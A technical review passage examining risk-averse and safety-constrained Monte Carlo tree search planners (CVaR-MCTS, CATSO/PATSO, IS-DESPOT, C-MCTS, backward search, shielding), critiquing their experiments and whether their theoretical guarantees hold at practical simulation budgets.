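A margin that is equal for all actions lowers every action's score in the selection formula by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. The margin could still influence the search by raising the penalty weight, but the published update for that weight uses the estimate without the margin. The two planners would therefore make the same choices, unless the implementation differs from the formulas.

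### Tests on hazards and traffic

Zhang and colleagues first tested both planners on a grid where an agent has 25 steps to reach the opposite corner. Each entry into a hazard cell adds 1 to the run's cost, and the operator limits the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to 5. Both planners brought this average (the CVaR) below the limit within 2,000 episodes, while ordinary tree search did not. Hazard cells in this test always add the cost, so a planner can identify one from a single simulated visit.

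The main experiments used a driving simulator with four settings: a highway, an intersection, a racetrack and a roundabout. Each run lasted 20 steps, and each planner had 30 runs per setting. The paper doesn't state the number of simulations per decision. A crash had a cost of 1, and smaller violations had lower costs. The reward combined speed with staying in lane. The following table gives the highway results for the tree searches. C-MCTS is the planner with a safety critic trained beforehand.

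| Planner | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Risk-averse tree search | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Wasserstein-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

The ranking was the same in the other three settings, but the experiment does not show whether the constraint had any effect. The limit on total cost was 0.2 per step, or 4 for the whole run. Every planner, including ordinary search, was far below the limit if the figures in the table are totals, and above it if they are averages per step.

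The settings also involved almost no conflict between reward and cost. In all 28 combinations of algorithm and setting, average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00, so a planner that maximised reward alone should have kept costs low too. Ordinary search ignores cost, but that can't explain why it did poorly on both. The published formulas also don't explain why the version with the margin did better than the one without.

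### CATSO and PATSO: a distribution for every action

Trinh and colleagues' planners have no separate cost. They maximise the CVaR of the return, so the tail now consists of the lowest returns. For each action at each node, they store a distribution of values instead of an average. Each simulation proceeds as follows.

At a node, the planner takes the stored values for each action and draws random weights for them. The weights match the observed frequencies on average, but they vary widely when the action has few visits. The planner computes the CVaR of each reweighted distribution, adds the bonus that Shah and colleagues introduced, and picks the action with the highest sum. This use of random draws to drive exploration is called Thompson sampling. After the simulator returns a reward r and a next state s′, the planner adds one new value to the action's distribution:

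$$r+\gamma\,\hat V(s'),\qquad \hat V(s')=\sum_{a'}\frac{N(s',a')}{N(s')}\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau(s',a')$$

The value of a state is thus a single number, the average CVaR of its actions, weighted by how often the search tried each action. When time runs out, the agent takes the root action with the highest CVaR. It calculates this CVaR from the stored counts, without random weights or a bonus.

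PATSO stores the sampled values themselves, as weighted particles. To save memory, the tested version keeps at most 32 to 128 particles per action. Above that limit, it replaces the two closest values with their weighted average. A crash that returns −990 would usually keep its own particle, because all the robot's other returns are far from it. Two different severe losses could still merge. A crash that hasn't been sampled has no particle, so the random weights don't account for it.

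CATSO assigns each sampled value to the nearest point on a grid and counts the samples at each point. Every count starts at one, so an unseen crash has some weight, but only if the grid covers the crash's return. The theory assumes a grid fixed in advance, but in the experiments the grid initially ran from 0 to 0.01 and widened only when a sampled value fell outside it. For the robot, such a grid would run from 0 to 10 until the first simulated crash, so a return of −990 would have no weight until then.

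The starting counts also affect the estimate. With 101 grid points and 311 clean trips, the starting counts make up about a quarter of the total. At τ = 0.05, the worst twentieth consists entirely of starting counts, and the estimated CVaR of the short road is about 1 instead of 10. The estimate for the long road, with 76 trips, is about 0.3 instead of 8. An action needs roughly 1,900 visits before its own results enter the estimate. Trinh and colleagues found that CATSO's performance varied little with grid size, although very small grids were too coarse.

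### Mixed results on five tasks

Trinh and colleagues compared their planners with three that maximise the average return: UCT and two closely related algorithms. Each search used between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, depending on the task. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds and evaluated the recommended action in 200 runs per seed. The table gives the average number of catastrophes per 200 runs and, in brackets, the CVaR of the return.

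| Task | τ | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 0.25 | 119.8 (−10.0) | 0 (2.0) | 0 (2.0) |
| Vehicle | 0.05 | 2.8 (−31.7) | 3.4 (−31.4) | 0 (−28.2) |
| Cliff shortcut | 0.05 | 8.1 (−14.6) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) |
| Betting | 0.25 | 21.1 (−16.0) | 2.0 (−5.6) | 8.5 (−13.7) |
| Guarded maze | 0.25 | 61.7 (−0.132) | 1.3 (−0.042) | 0 (−0.039) |

On the cliff task, the short route passes through wind that blows the agent over the edge 2% of the time. UCT usually took the short route, while CATSO and PATSO took the longer one and never fell in 10,000 evaluation runs each.

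The treasure task shows how much such caution can reduce average reward. The agent can take a certain reward of 2 or pursue a treasure, which yields 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. Pursuing the treasure yields 194 on average, so UCT's choice was right for its objective of maximizing average reward. A "catastrophe" here means losing 10, which happens with probability 0.6. The tail-averse planners gave up 192 units of average reward to avoid it, because the CVaR at τ = 0.25 excludes the chance of winning 500.

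CATSO was no better than UCT on the vehicle task, in which the agent drives along different types of road. Driving on a highway has a 40% chance of costing 10, which counts as a catastrophe. A highway costs 4.8 on average and a street 3.4, so even a planner that only minimises average cost has reason to avoid highways. That left CATSO little room to improve on UCT. PATSO had no catastrophes, and its CVaR of −28.2 was close to the −28 that seven stretches of the safest road would give.

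A more accurate root value did not always lead to a better choice of action. On the vehicle task, CATSO's root value was off by 1.4 and PATSO's by 5.1, yet PATSO chose better. On the betting task, PATSO had the smaller error, but CATSO chose better. The root value includes the effect of the search's exploratory actions, whereas the choice depends only on how the actions compare. The theorem of Trinh and colleagues covers the root value.

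The planners also optimize nested CVaR, while the table reports static CVaR, which is a slightly different objective. A planner could therefore be optimal for nested CVaR and still score below the best possible static CVaR. Trinh and colleagues also chose τ separately for each task while tuning the planners, whereas an operator would normally set it beforehand as part of the goal.

Their budgets were 26 to 258 times the 387 simulations per decision in the Manhattan task. In 10,000 simulations of a hazard like the wind, about 200 would end in a fall. Even the robot's crash would occur about ten times if every simulation took the short road. The results therefore show that storing a distribution helps a planner respond to bad outcomes it has sampled, but they don't show whether it helps with outcomes the planner hasn't sampled.

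### When the model itself is uncertain

So far the simulator has been correct, even if the planner couldn't read its probabilities. If the probabilities themselves are in doubt, bad outcomes in separate steps are no longer independent. Suppose an operator believes that the short road is perfectly safe with probability 0.9, and otherwise has a 1% chance of a crash on each trip. The chance of a crash on a single trip is then 0.001. Over 100 trips, with repairs after any crash, the average number of crashes is 0.1, the same as if the operator knew the probability was 0.001. But the average in the worst 5% of cases is 1.7 crashes, compared with 1.1 for the known probability, because a dangerous road raises the risk on every trip.

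Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a tree search that maximises the static CVaR of the return, counting both the uncertainty about the model and the randomness within it. The planner starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed step. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) had earlier proposed a search in which an adversary changes only the agent's belief about the models. Their planner, RAMCP, is unrelated to the planner of the same name by Chatterjee and colleagues.

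Rigter and colleagues make the adversary behind static CVaR a player in the search. The adversary can spend its allowance, a factor of at most 1/τ for any complete run, on making a bad model more likely, on making bad outcomes more likely within a model, or on both. The tree therefore has three kinds of node:

1. At an agent node, the search picks the action with the highest average return plus an exploration bonus.
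2. At an adversary node, it picks a set of multipliers for the possible next states, looking for the lowest return.
3. At a chance node, it samples the next state from the adjusted probabilities and reduces the adversary's allowance accordingly.

The adversary can choose from infinitely many sets of multipliers, so the search starts with one set and gradually adds others. To choose each new set, it fits a statistical model to the returns found so far and looks for multipliers likely to produce a lower return. Choosing new sets at random gave worse results for the same computing time.

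This design makes dangerous outcomes more frequent during the search. At τ = 0.05, the adversary can multiply the robot's crash probability by 20, from 0.001 to 0.02. At that higher rate, 149 simulated trips give a 95% chance of seeing a crash, compared with 2,995 at the natural rate. However, the planner needs the probabilities to calculate which multipliers are allowed, so it can't use a black-box simulator. It must also calculate the updated distribution over models at every chance node, which rules out complicated beliefs.

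The method also relies on the decomposition of Chow and colleagues, so the flaw that Hau and colleagues found in that decomposition can lead to a poor choice here too.

Rigter and colleagues tested the planner on two tasks, with 100,000 simulations for the first decision and 25,000 for each later one. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet on six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, which averages 10/11 under its initial belief. In the driving task, the agent crosses a road network without knowing how long each type of road takes. The researchers ran 2,000 episodes, drawing a new model for each one. The table gives the average return over the worst 3% of episodes, the worst 20% and all of them.

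| Planner | Betting: worst 3% | Worst 20% | All | Driving: worst 3% | Worst 20% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, τ = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Risk-averse, τ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Maximises the average | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

At τ = 0.03 in the betting game, the risk-averse planner hardly bet and kept its 10 units. At τ = 0.2, its advantage over the ordinary planner was 3 units, about twice the standard error of the difference. The gains were clearer in the driving task. Even with 2,000 episodes, the worst 3% is only 60 episodes.

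Another planner in the comparison shows why uncertainty about the model matters. It averaged the possible models into one before planning, so it treated each round as an independent bet with a 1/11 chance of losing. The chance of losing six rounds in a row would then be 1 in 1.8 million, but under the true initial belief it is 1.9%, because a few losses usually mean the odds are bad. At τ = 0.03 this planner kept betting, and it lost everything in the worst 3% of its episodes.

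## Can a planner find rare failures that ordinary simulations miss?

A search with 387 simulations has at most a 3.8% chance of sampling a crash that happens once in 10,000 trips. A better selection rule can't raise that limit, by the two-simulator argument. To do better, the planner needs something that ordinary simulations don't supply, such as a list of possible outcomes, a way to change the crash rate in the simulator, the results of earlier training, or a description of the failure itself.

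### Evaluating every listed outcome

If the model lists an action's possible next states and their probabilities, the planner can evaluate each state once, however unlikely it is, and average the results using those probabilities. The short road has two outcomes, so two evaluations give its exact expected cost of 0.001. Two would still be enough if the crash probability were one in a billion. RAMCP and Vulcan read probabilities from the model and use this kind of calculation.

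Rare failures are hard to find because there are so many possible outcomes. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* that a complete tree grows exponentially with its depth when the agent has to allow for every action and observation. Their aircraft task has three actions and 18 observations, which makes 54 branches per step and about 459 million after five steps. Their version of Pac-Man has 4,096 branches per step and about 16.8 million after two steps.

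When outcomes are continuous, a planner cannot list them all. Suppose the robot overturns in any gust more than four standard deviations above the mean, which is about one gust in 32,000. A planner can divide the possible gusts into bands and evaluate one gust from each. But if the top band starts at three standard deviations and the planner evaluates a gust at 3.3, it estimates that the robot has zero probability of overturning.

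A planner doesn't need the whole list of outcomes if the crash probability p is known and the simulator can be placed in the crashed state. It can then evaluate the crash once, sample only the ordinary outcomes, and combine the two results with weights p and 1 − p. Someone must still have identified the crash as a separate outcome.

### Drawing the hazard more often

Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used to learn about rare events, can also serve a planner. The planner draws runs x₁, …, x_n from an altered distribution q, in which the hazard is more frequent, and gives each run a weight equal to its true probability divided by its altered one. The estimated crash probability is

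$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{crash in }x_i\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where the indicator is 1 for a run that crashes and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true probability, provided that q gives every possible crash some chance of occurring.

If a crash has a probability of 0.0001 per simulation and the planner raises its sampling rate to 0.1, 1,000 simulations will produce an average of about 100 crashes instead of 0.1. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 to correct for the higher rate. The relative standard error of the estimated crash probability falls from 316% to 9.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.1 million simulations for the same precision.

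Raising the crash rate in the simulator would also help the delivery robot keep to its budget. With B = 0.0005 and 311 simulated trips on the short road, a planner that counted crashes at their natural rate exceeded the budget by 54% on average. If the simulator used a crash rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the same number of trips would include about 31 crashes, and the average excess would fall to about 3%.

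The weights can add noise to everything else the planner estimates. In the example with p = 0.0001, a clean trip has a weight of 1.11. If 80 of the 1,000 trips crash instead of the expected 100, the weights add up to 1,022, and a reward that is always 10 has an estimated average of 10.2. Dividing by the total weight instead of by n removes this error but adds a small bias to other estimates.

### IS-DESPOT

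Luo and colleagues developed IS-DESPOT by adding importance sampling to DESPOT, a planner for problems in which the agent can't see the state. DESPOT samples a fixed number of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determines every later chance event. Its search tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios, and it doesn't use UCT's selection rule. IS-DESPOT draws the scenarios from the importance distribution q, weights them, and searches the tree for the plan with the highest weighted reward.

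Their formula for the best q makes a state more likely to be drawn if its later rewards are large, whether positive or negative, or vary greatly. To apply it, they ran ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times on each task beforehand. They grouped states by a few features, such as distance to the nearest mine, and recorded the mean and variance of the later rewards in each group.

The table shows the average total reward with one second of planning per decision. POMCP is the tree search that CC-POMCP extends. The IS-DESPOT figures are for the version that divides by the total weight.

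| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind one of two doors | −5.6 | −2.2 | 3.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −4.2 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Clearing landmines | −17.1 | −11.1 | −3.7 |
| Rocksample | 15.3 | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts | 294 | 318 | 327 |

In this version of the tiger game, the tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1% of the time, but meeting it there carries a penalty of 10,000. The learned sampling distribution q raises that 1% to 60%. With 32 scenarios, ordinary sampling has a 28% chance of including the tiger on the right at least once, while IS-DESPOT includes it about 19 times. IS-DESPOT came close to the best possible reward with 32 scenarios, and DESPOT did not match it with 500. The two planners did about equally well on Rocksample, which has no rare disasters.

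Luo and colleagues also used the method to control the speed of a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. They wrote q by hand to make three events more frequent: a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, the brakes failing several times in a row, and a pedestrian walking straight into the vehicle. In 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times IS-DESPOT's, with similar travel times. All the plotted collision rates are below one in a thousand, so the comparison is based on fewer than 15 collisions for each planner. They could stage only one scene with the real vehicle. In it, DESPOT accelerated and then needed an emergency stop, while IS-DESPOT slowed down in time.

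### When the sampling distribution is wrong

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) calls the choice of q the key design problem, and a bad choice can be worse than ordinary sampling. Suppose q lowers the probability of the robot's crash from 0.001 to 0.0001. In 1,000 simulations, the planner usually sees no crash. If it sees one, that crash has a weight of 10, so the estimated crash probability is 0.01, ten times too high. If the crash has zero probability under q, the estimate is always zero, and the mistake can't be detected from the results.

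A q learned from data can make this error. Luo and colleagues' method lowers the sampling rate of states where the training runs showed little reward or variation. In the aircraft task, it gives no weight to states where the two aircraft are too far apart to meet in the remaining steps. That is correct for those states, but a group of states that can lead to a rare disaster would look equally harmless if the disaster had not occurred in the 50,000 training runs. A disaster that occurs once in a million runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50,000.

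Writing q by hand is not reliable either. For the Pac-Man task, Luo and colleagues wrote a q that made the ghosts chase the player more often, by the same amount at every distance. It earned a reward of 317, no better than DESPOT's 318. The learned q increased the chasing by an amount that depended on the ghost's distance, and it earned 327.

Raising a hazard's probability too far makes estimates from long runs less reliable, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose a planner raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 at each of 20 steps. Only 12% of runs then finish without a crash, each with a weight of 8.2, so the planner's estimate of ordinary rewards depends on about an eighth of its simulations. The bound that Luo and colleagues prove includes an error term proportional to the largest possible weight. Raising the probability only to 0.01 would keep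 the weight of a crash-free run at 1.2, and 18% of runs would still include a crash.

Luo and colleagues write that their planner needs only a black-box simulator. That is enough to compute the weights, because the learned q is the natural distribution multiplied by a known factor, so the unknown probabilities cancel. But a planner that can't set the hazard's rate would have to draw many outcomes from the natural distribution and keep mostly the dangerous ones, and the hazard would still appear in those draws at its natural rate.

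Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to learn q for much rarer events. They estimate how often a language model produces particular outputs, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They use a second language model as q and adjust its weights by gradient methods. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings they could check best. Their method estimates the probability of an event specified in advance, for a fixed model, and doesn't choose actions.

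### Learning costs before deployment

A planner can also do most of its sampling before the agent starts work. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) is designed for expected-cost budgets and uses two simulators. A detailed simulator, too slow for planning in real time, supplies training data, and the search itself uses a simpler one.

During training, the method repeatedly solves the task with a penalty λ on cost, adjusting λ until the expected cost is just within the limit. It keeps the runs from every value of λ it tries, so the data include both reckless and cautious behaviour. It then trains several neural networks, together called a safety critic, on these runs to predict the future cost of an action. If the resulting planner exceeds the cost limit in the detailed simulator, the method collects more data and trains the critic again.

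During the search, C-MCTS consults the critic whenever it adds actions to the tree. It prunes an action at depth t if

$$C_{\text{path}}+\gamma^t\,\hat Q_C(s,a)>B$$

where C_path is the discounted cost on the path from the root and Q̂_C is the critic's average prediction. The rest of the search is ordinary UCT on reward, with no λ to adjust. For the delivery robot with B = 0.0005, an accurate critic would predict a cost of 0.001 for the short road and prune it, which rules out the even mixture. The published steps also compare every path with the full budget and count costs only from the current root. Unless the program lowers B after each real decision, an agent could therefore repeat the even gamble described earlier without limit.

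Training a critic in advance doesn't reduce the number of crashes needed to estimate the risk. Predicting the short road's crash probability to within 20% still takes about 96,000 trips, unless the critic can learn from similar roads. But those trips are needed only once, instead of before every decision.

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared C-MCTS with CC-POMCP on Rocksample, where each use of the sensor had a cost of 1 and the budget was 1. On an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks, C-MCTS earned a reward of 7.1 with about a thousand simulations per decision, while CC-POMCP earned 5.3 with about a million. C-MCTS also stayed closer to the budget and exceeded it less often. The simulation counts exclude training and the time the networks take. The researchers did not compare running times because the two programs were written in different languages. Every use of the sensor has the same certain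 cost, so the test provides little evidence about whether either planner can find rare failures.

A second task tested what happens when the planning simulator lacks a hazard. An agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid where wind at the top pushed it downwards with probability 0.3, possibly into unsafe squares. The planning simulator had no wind, and the training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. CC-POMCP, with about a million simulations per decision, often took the windy route and entered unsafe squares. More simulations could not have helped, because none included wind. C-MCTS took the other route with 512 simulations and had no violations in 100 runs.

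The critic depends on the detailed simulator in the same way. In another Rocksample test, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained it in two simulators that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, by up to 11.7% in one and 32.5% in the other. The smaller error led to safer behaviour. With the larger error, the average cost was further below the budget, but individual runs exceeded the budget because the critic relied too heavily on the sensor.

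### When the predictors disagree

C-MCTS uses several networks because their disagreement can reveal a lack of training data. If the standard deviation of their predictions for an action exceeds a threshold, the planner ignores those predictions and still expands the action. The published algorithm prunes only actions that the networks agree are too costly, so it does not check the least familiar actions for safety.

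With a strict disagreement threshold of 0.1, the agent's average cost exceeded the budget because the planner discarded most of the critic's predictions, including correct warnings. The agent stayed within the budget and had far fewer violations with a looser threshold of 0.5.

Blocking every action on which the networks disagree would be more cautious, but could leave the agent with no permitted action in an unfamiliar place. It also wouldn't catch a hazard missing from the training data. If no training run on the short road ended in a crash, all the networks could predict a cost of zero.

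### Searching backwards from the failure

A planner that searches forward from the present may never reach a rare failure, but it can instead start from the failure and work out what could have led there. If the robot can see its state and has the transition table, one backward step from the crash leads to the short road, whatever the value of p.

This is harder when the agent has only a belief about its state. *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a belief that gives the failure probability 1. The search samples an observation the agent could have just received and picks the action before it with a rule like UCT's. It then looks for an earlier belief that Bayes' rule would update to the current one, given that action and observation.

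A linear program finds the closest-fitting beliefs among those at which the agent's policy would choose that action and the observation is likely enough. The search samples one of these beliefs and repeats the process from there. This builds a tree of situations that can end in the failure, each with an estimated probability of doing so.

The method tests a fixed policy and doesn't choose actions. An operator can use the tree to warn a driver or to retrain the policy on the dangerous beliefs. The tree could also shorten a forward search. In the earlier example with four actions per step, it took about three million random simulations to see a catastrophe that had probability 0.001 after a particular sequence of five actions. If a backward search has marked the state reached after the first three of those actions, about 190 random simulations give a 95% chance of reaching it.

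Yildiz and colleagues tested the method on a car turning left at an intersection. They built a tree of 5,261 beliefs by working back two seconds from a collision, then retrained the policy on those beliefs. The table gives the median estimated probability that a belief leads to a collision.

| Time before collision | Original policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 s | 20% | 1.4% |
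| 2.0 s | 5% | 0.000008% |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the published results for the original policy list a median or mean above the maximum at several intermediate times, which is impossible. In a separate grid task, retraining cut the median risk one step before the failure from 21% to 0.1%, but the highest risk only fell from 29% to 28%.

The estimated probability is meant to be a lower bound, because it covers only the sequence of observations recorded in the tree. Suppose a belief leads to a crash through one sequence with probability 0.03 and through another with probability 0.04. If the tree contains only the first, the estimate is 0.03 instead of 0.07. Retraining could remove the recorded sequence and make the unrecorded one more likely, so lowering this bound doesn't guarantee that the true risk won't rise, contrary to what Yildiz and colleagues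 argue.

The tree also doesn't show how often the agent reaches a dangerous belief. The search needs the full tables of transition and observation probabilities, which Yildiz and colleagues estimated for the driving task from 100,000 ordinary simulated scenarios. Such a sample would miss an event with a one-in-a-million probability per scenario 90% of the time. The tables would then give the event a probability of zero, and the backward search could not pass through it.

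### Blocking actions by a verified rule

A shield is a rule, checked in advance against a model, that blocks unsafe actions regardless of the planner's estimates. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) built shields into POMCP in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. Before the agent starts, a logic solver computes the set of situations from which some policy is certain to reach the goal without entering an unsafe state. The search then prunes any action that could lead out of this set.

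Such a shield requires information about which outcomes are possible, but not about how likely they are. It blocks an action that could lead to a crash even if the probability is one in a billion. In nine test models, POMCP without a shield entered unsafe states between 0.5 and 192 times per run on average, even with 40,000 simulations per decision, while POMCP with a shield never entered one. Each model was run only ten times, but the evidence for the shield comes more from the proof than from these runs. The protection still has a gap, because the planner represents its belief by sampled particles, which may omit an unsafe state.

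Computing the shield is slow. The solver did not finish within an hour on three of the nine models, one of which had only 1,081 states. Splitting a model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, made it possible to compute shields for 1.2 million states, but it also rules out some safe routes that pass back and forth between rooms. On the largest model, the best shielded version had an average return of 540, compared with 1,008 for unshielded POMCP.

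A shield that blocks every risk would never let the robot take the short road. If the operator accepts a small risk, the shield has a harder task. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee that the failure probability stays within a limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose the agent is sent at random to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one action that is certain to cause failure, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. A shield in the first room can't tell what the agent would have done in the second, so to guarantee the limit it must block some safe policies.

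A common compromise blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee safety, because several acceptable risks can add up to more than the limit. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent instead chooses an action along with a permitted failure probability for each possible next state. The shield requires these probabilities to be attainable and to fit within the current allowance, much like the two conditions for a sound budget update. Heck and colleagues build shields gradually from records of histories and actions. These shields are safe from the start and become less restrictive as the records grow, but they may need very large records.

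Experts can supply rules when nobody can verify a model. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) blocks actions that depart from the behaviour experts expect. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot may move fast only if the probability that an aisle is cluttered is below 7%. Experts supply the form of the rule, and the method sets the 7% threshold using the planner's earlier runs. Shielding improved POMCP's performance in two tasks, but it doesn't prove that the permitted actions are safe.

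### Where knowledge of the hazard comes from

Suppose a bridge on the short road has a defect that no model includes. The list of outcomes contains no collapse, so importance sampling cannot sample one more often. A critic trained in the detailed simulator learns to treat the bridge as safe. A backward search can start from a robot in the river, but it finds no action that leads there. A shield permits the road, and its safety proof is correct for the model it was given. Each method can reveal a known hazard with few simulations, but only if someone has included the hazard in a model, a set of training runs or a definition of failure.

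For the self-driving vehicle, Luo and colleagues chose the three events to make more frequent by studying near-collisions in their earlier experiments with DESPOT.

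## Do the guarantees hold at practical budgets, or only in the limit?

Most of the planners in the earlier sections come with a theorem, but for those that learn probabilities by sampling, none of the theorems gives a useful bound on risk at practical budgets of about 100 to 100,000 simulations per decision. Some give no required number of simulations, while others require far too many or depend on constants that nobody has calculated. Planners that read exact probabilities from a model have more useful guarantees. For example, RAMCP's bound on the probability of failure holds after any number of simulations, although it is trivial if the search has found no successful path. Zhitnikov and Indelman's guarantee also holds whenever the search stops, but it covers only the tree built by then.

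| Planner | What the theorem covers | Main conditions | Can an operator calculate n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | The probability of a wrong root action tends to zero | Bounded rewards; the original proof is in dispute | No |
| UCT with the larger bonus | The error in the root's average reward shrinks like n^(−1/2) | Bounded rewards; suitable constants in the bonus | Only with the gap between the two best actions |
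| Threshold UCT | Expected cost is at most B + ε | Some policy stays within B | No |
| CVaR-MCTS | The CVaR of cost is at most ε above its limit, with probability 1 − δ | The estimate is within the limit; samples are independent | Yes, for each node |
| Wasserstein-MCTS | The CVaR of cost is within its limit, with a stated probability | The estimate plus a margin is within the limit | Yes, through the constant ε₀ |
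| ERM-MCTS | The root's entropic risk converges to the optimum, with an error like n^(−1/2) | Bounded costs; one best action at each node | No, constants unstated |
| CATSO and PATSO | The average error in the root's nested CVaR is at most C/√n | One best action at each node; a fixed grid or unlimited particles | No, C unstated |

Only the theorems for Threshold UCT, CVaR-MCTS and Wasserstein-MCTS concern a safety limit. The other theorems describe how close the root's estimate comes to the best achievable value.

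### Samples that are not independent

UCT's exploration bonus comes from an inequality that assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. Coquelin and Munos pointed out in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that rewards inside a tree do not meet this assumption, so the average plus the bonus may not be a true upper confidence bound.

Shah and colleagues' criticism of the 2006 proof concerns the same problem. According to Santos and colleagues, the objection is that search with the logarithmic bonus lacks exponential concentration, the property that the probability of an error falls exponentially as the size of the error grows. The dispute is about how fast the search converges, since UCT keeps returning to every branch whether or not the disputed step is correct.

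With the larger bonus, Shah and colleagues proved a weaker property, in which the probability of an error falls only as a power of its size. Cömer and colleagues extended this to actions with random results. In the version that Trinh and colleagues use, the estimate V̂ of a value V satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat V-V|>\varepsilon\big)\le\frac{c}{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant c. The difference matters when a planner divides δ among many decisions. With exponential concentration, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.00025 for each of 200 decisions takes about 2.4 times as many simulations. With the formula above it takes 200 times as many.

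In practice, the larger bonus brings UCT back to the short road much sooner. In the earlier example of a crash on the tenth simulated trip, UCT needed about 10^208 simulations to return. With the larger bonus and the same constant of √2, it needs about 237,000, which is still far too many for most planners, though a fast program could run them.

Neither bonus protects against the worst cases. Coquelin and Munos measure regret, the total reward that a search loses compared with always following the best branch. In the limit, UCT's regret grows only like the logarithm of the number of simulations, n. But on a tree of depth D designed to mislead the search, the phase before that limit can last for a number of simulations given by a tower of exponentials (e to the power of e, and so on) with D − 1 levels. Replacing ln N(s) with √N(s) in the bonus, which gives the repaired form, shortens this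 phase to about exp(exp(D)) simulations but raises the regret in the limit to the order of √n. Orseau and Munos gave a number for their chain of 25 choices, but these formulas leave out constants, so they don't give one for a particular tree.

### Threshold UCT: enough simulations, but how many?

Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every ε above zero there is some n at which Threshold UCT's expected cost is at most B + ε. The proof has three steps:

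1. With enough simulations, the search visits every possible history as often as required.
2. The counted probabilities then come close to the true ones.
3. With nearly correct probabilities, the budget update keeps the expected cost near B.

The first step needs only a bonus that keeps growing while the search neglects an action, so the proof avoids the dispute over UCT's rate. But it relies on visits to unattractive actions, which grow only like the logarithm of visits to the node above. If the search tries such an action about ln N times in N visits, then ten visits to an unattractive second action, after an unattractive first one, require e^10, or about 22,000, visits to the node between them. Those visits require e^22,026, or about 10^9,566, simulations. A third unattractive action would add another exponential.

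Threshold UCT reaches attractive branches much sooner, and an agent mostly needs good estimates for the branches it plans to follow. The proof doesn't use this, because it requires accurate probabilities everywhere. The theorem also guarantees nothing about reward, so a planner that always took the long road would satisfy it.

### CVaR-MCTS: 590,000 visits to every node

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* gives an explicit number. If the estimated CVaR of cost is within the operator's limit, the true CVaR exceeds that limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once every internal node has at least

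$$N=\frac{4\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{\tau^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

visits, where K is the number of separate cost limits. The table uses one limit and δ = 0.05.

| τ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 590,000 | 59 million |
| 0.01 | 14.8 million | 1.48 billion |

These visit counts are for each node. With four actions per step and no randomness, the tree has 256 nodes four steps below the root, so giving each of them 590,000 visits takes 151 million simulations.

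A tolerance of 0.1 is also too loose for the delivery robot, whose short road has a CVaR of cost of only 0.02 at τ = 0.05. To be sure of excluding that road under a limit of 0.01, the operator would need a tolerance below 0.01, which requires more than 59 million visits.

The proof in the appendix divides the total cost by the number of steps, so that it lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed ε, the tolerance on total cost therefore grows with the length of the task. Over 20 steps, an ε of 0.1 is 2 units of total cost, half of the limit in the paper's driving tests. A tolerance of 0.1 units of total cost would take 400 times as many visits, or 236 million per node. The appendix also uses the same symbol for the number of simulations and the number of steps. It sets N equal to H and ends with a condition on H, so the theorem, read literally, would require a task with 590,000 steps.

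The largest gap in the proof is that it treats the simulations as independent draws, although CVaR-MCTS keeps changing its choices below each node. If the simulations were independent runs of one fixed policy, a standard inequality for sampled distributions would improve on the published result, requiring about 74,000 visits at τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, an eighth of the published number. No one has proved either number for a search whose choices are still changing.

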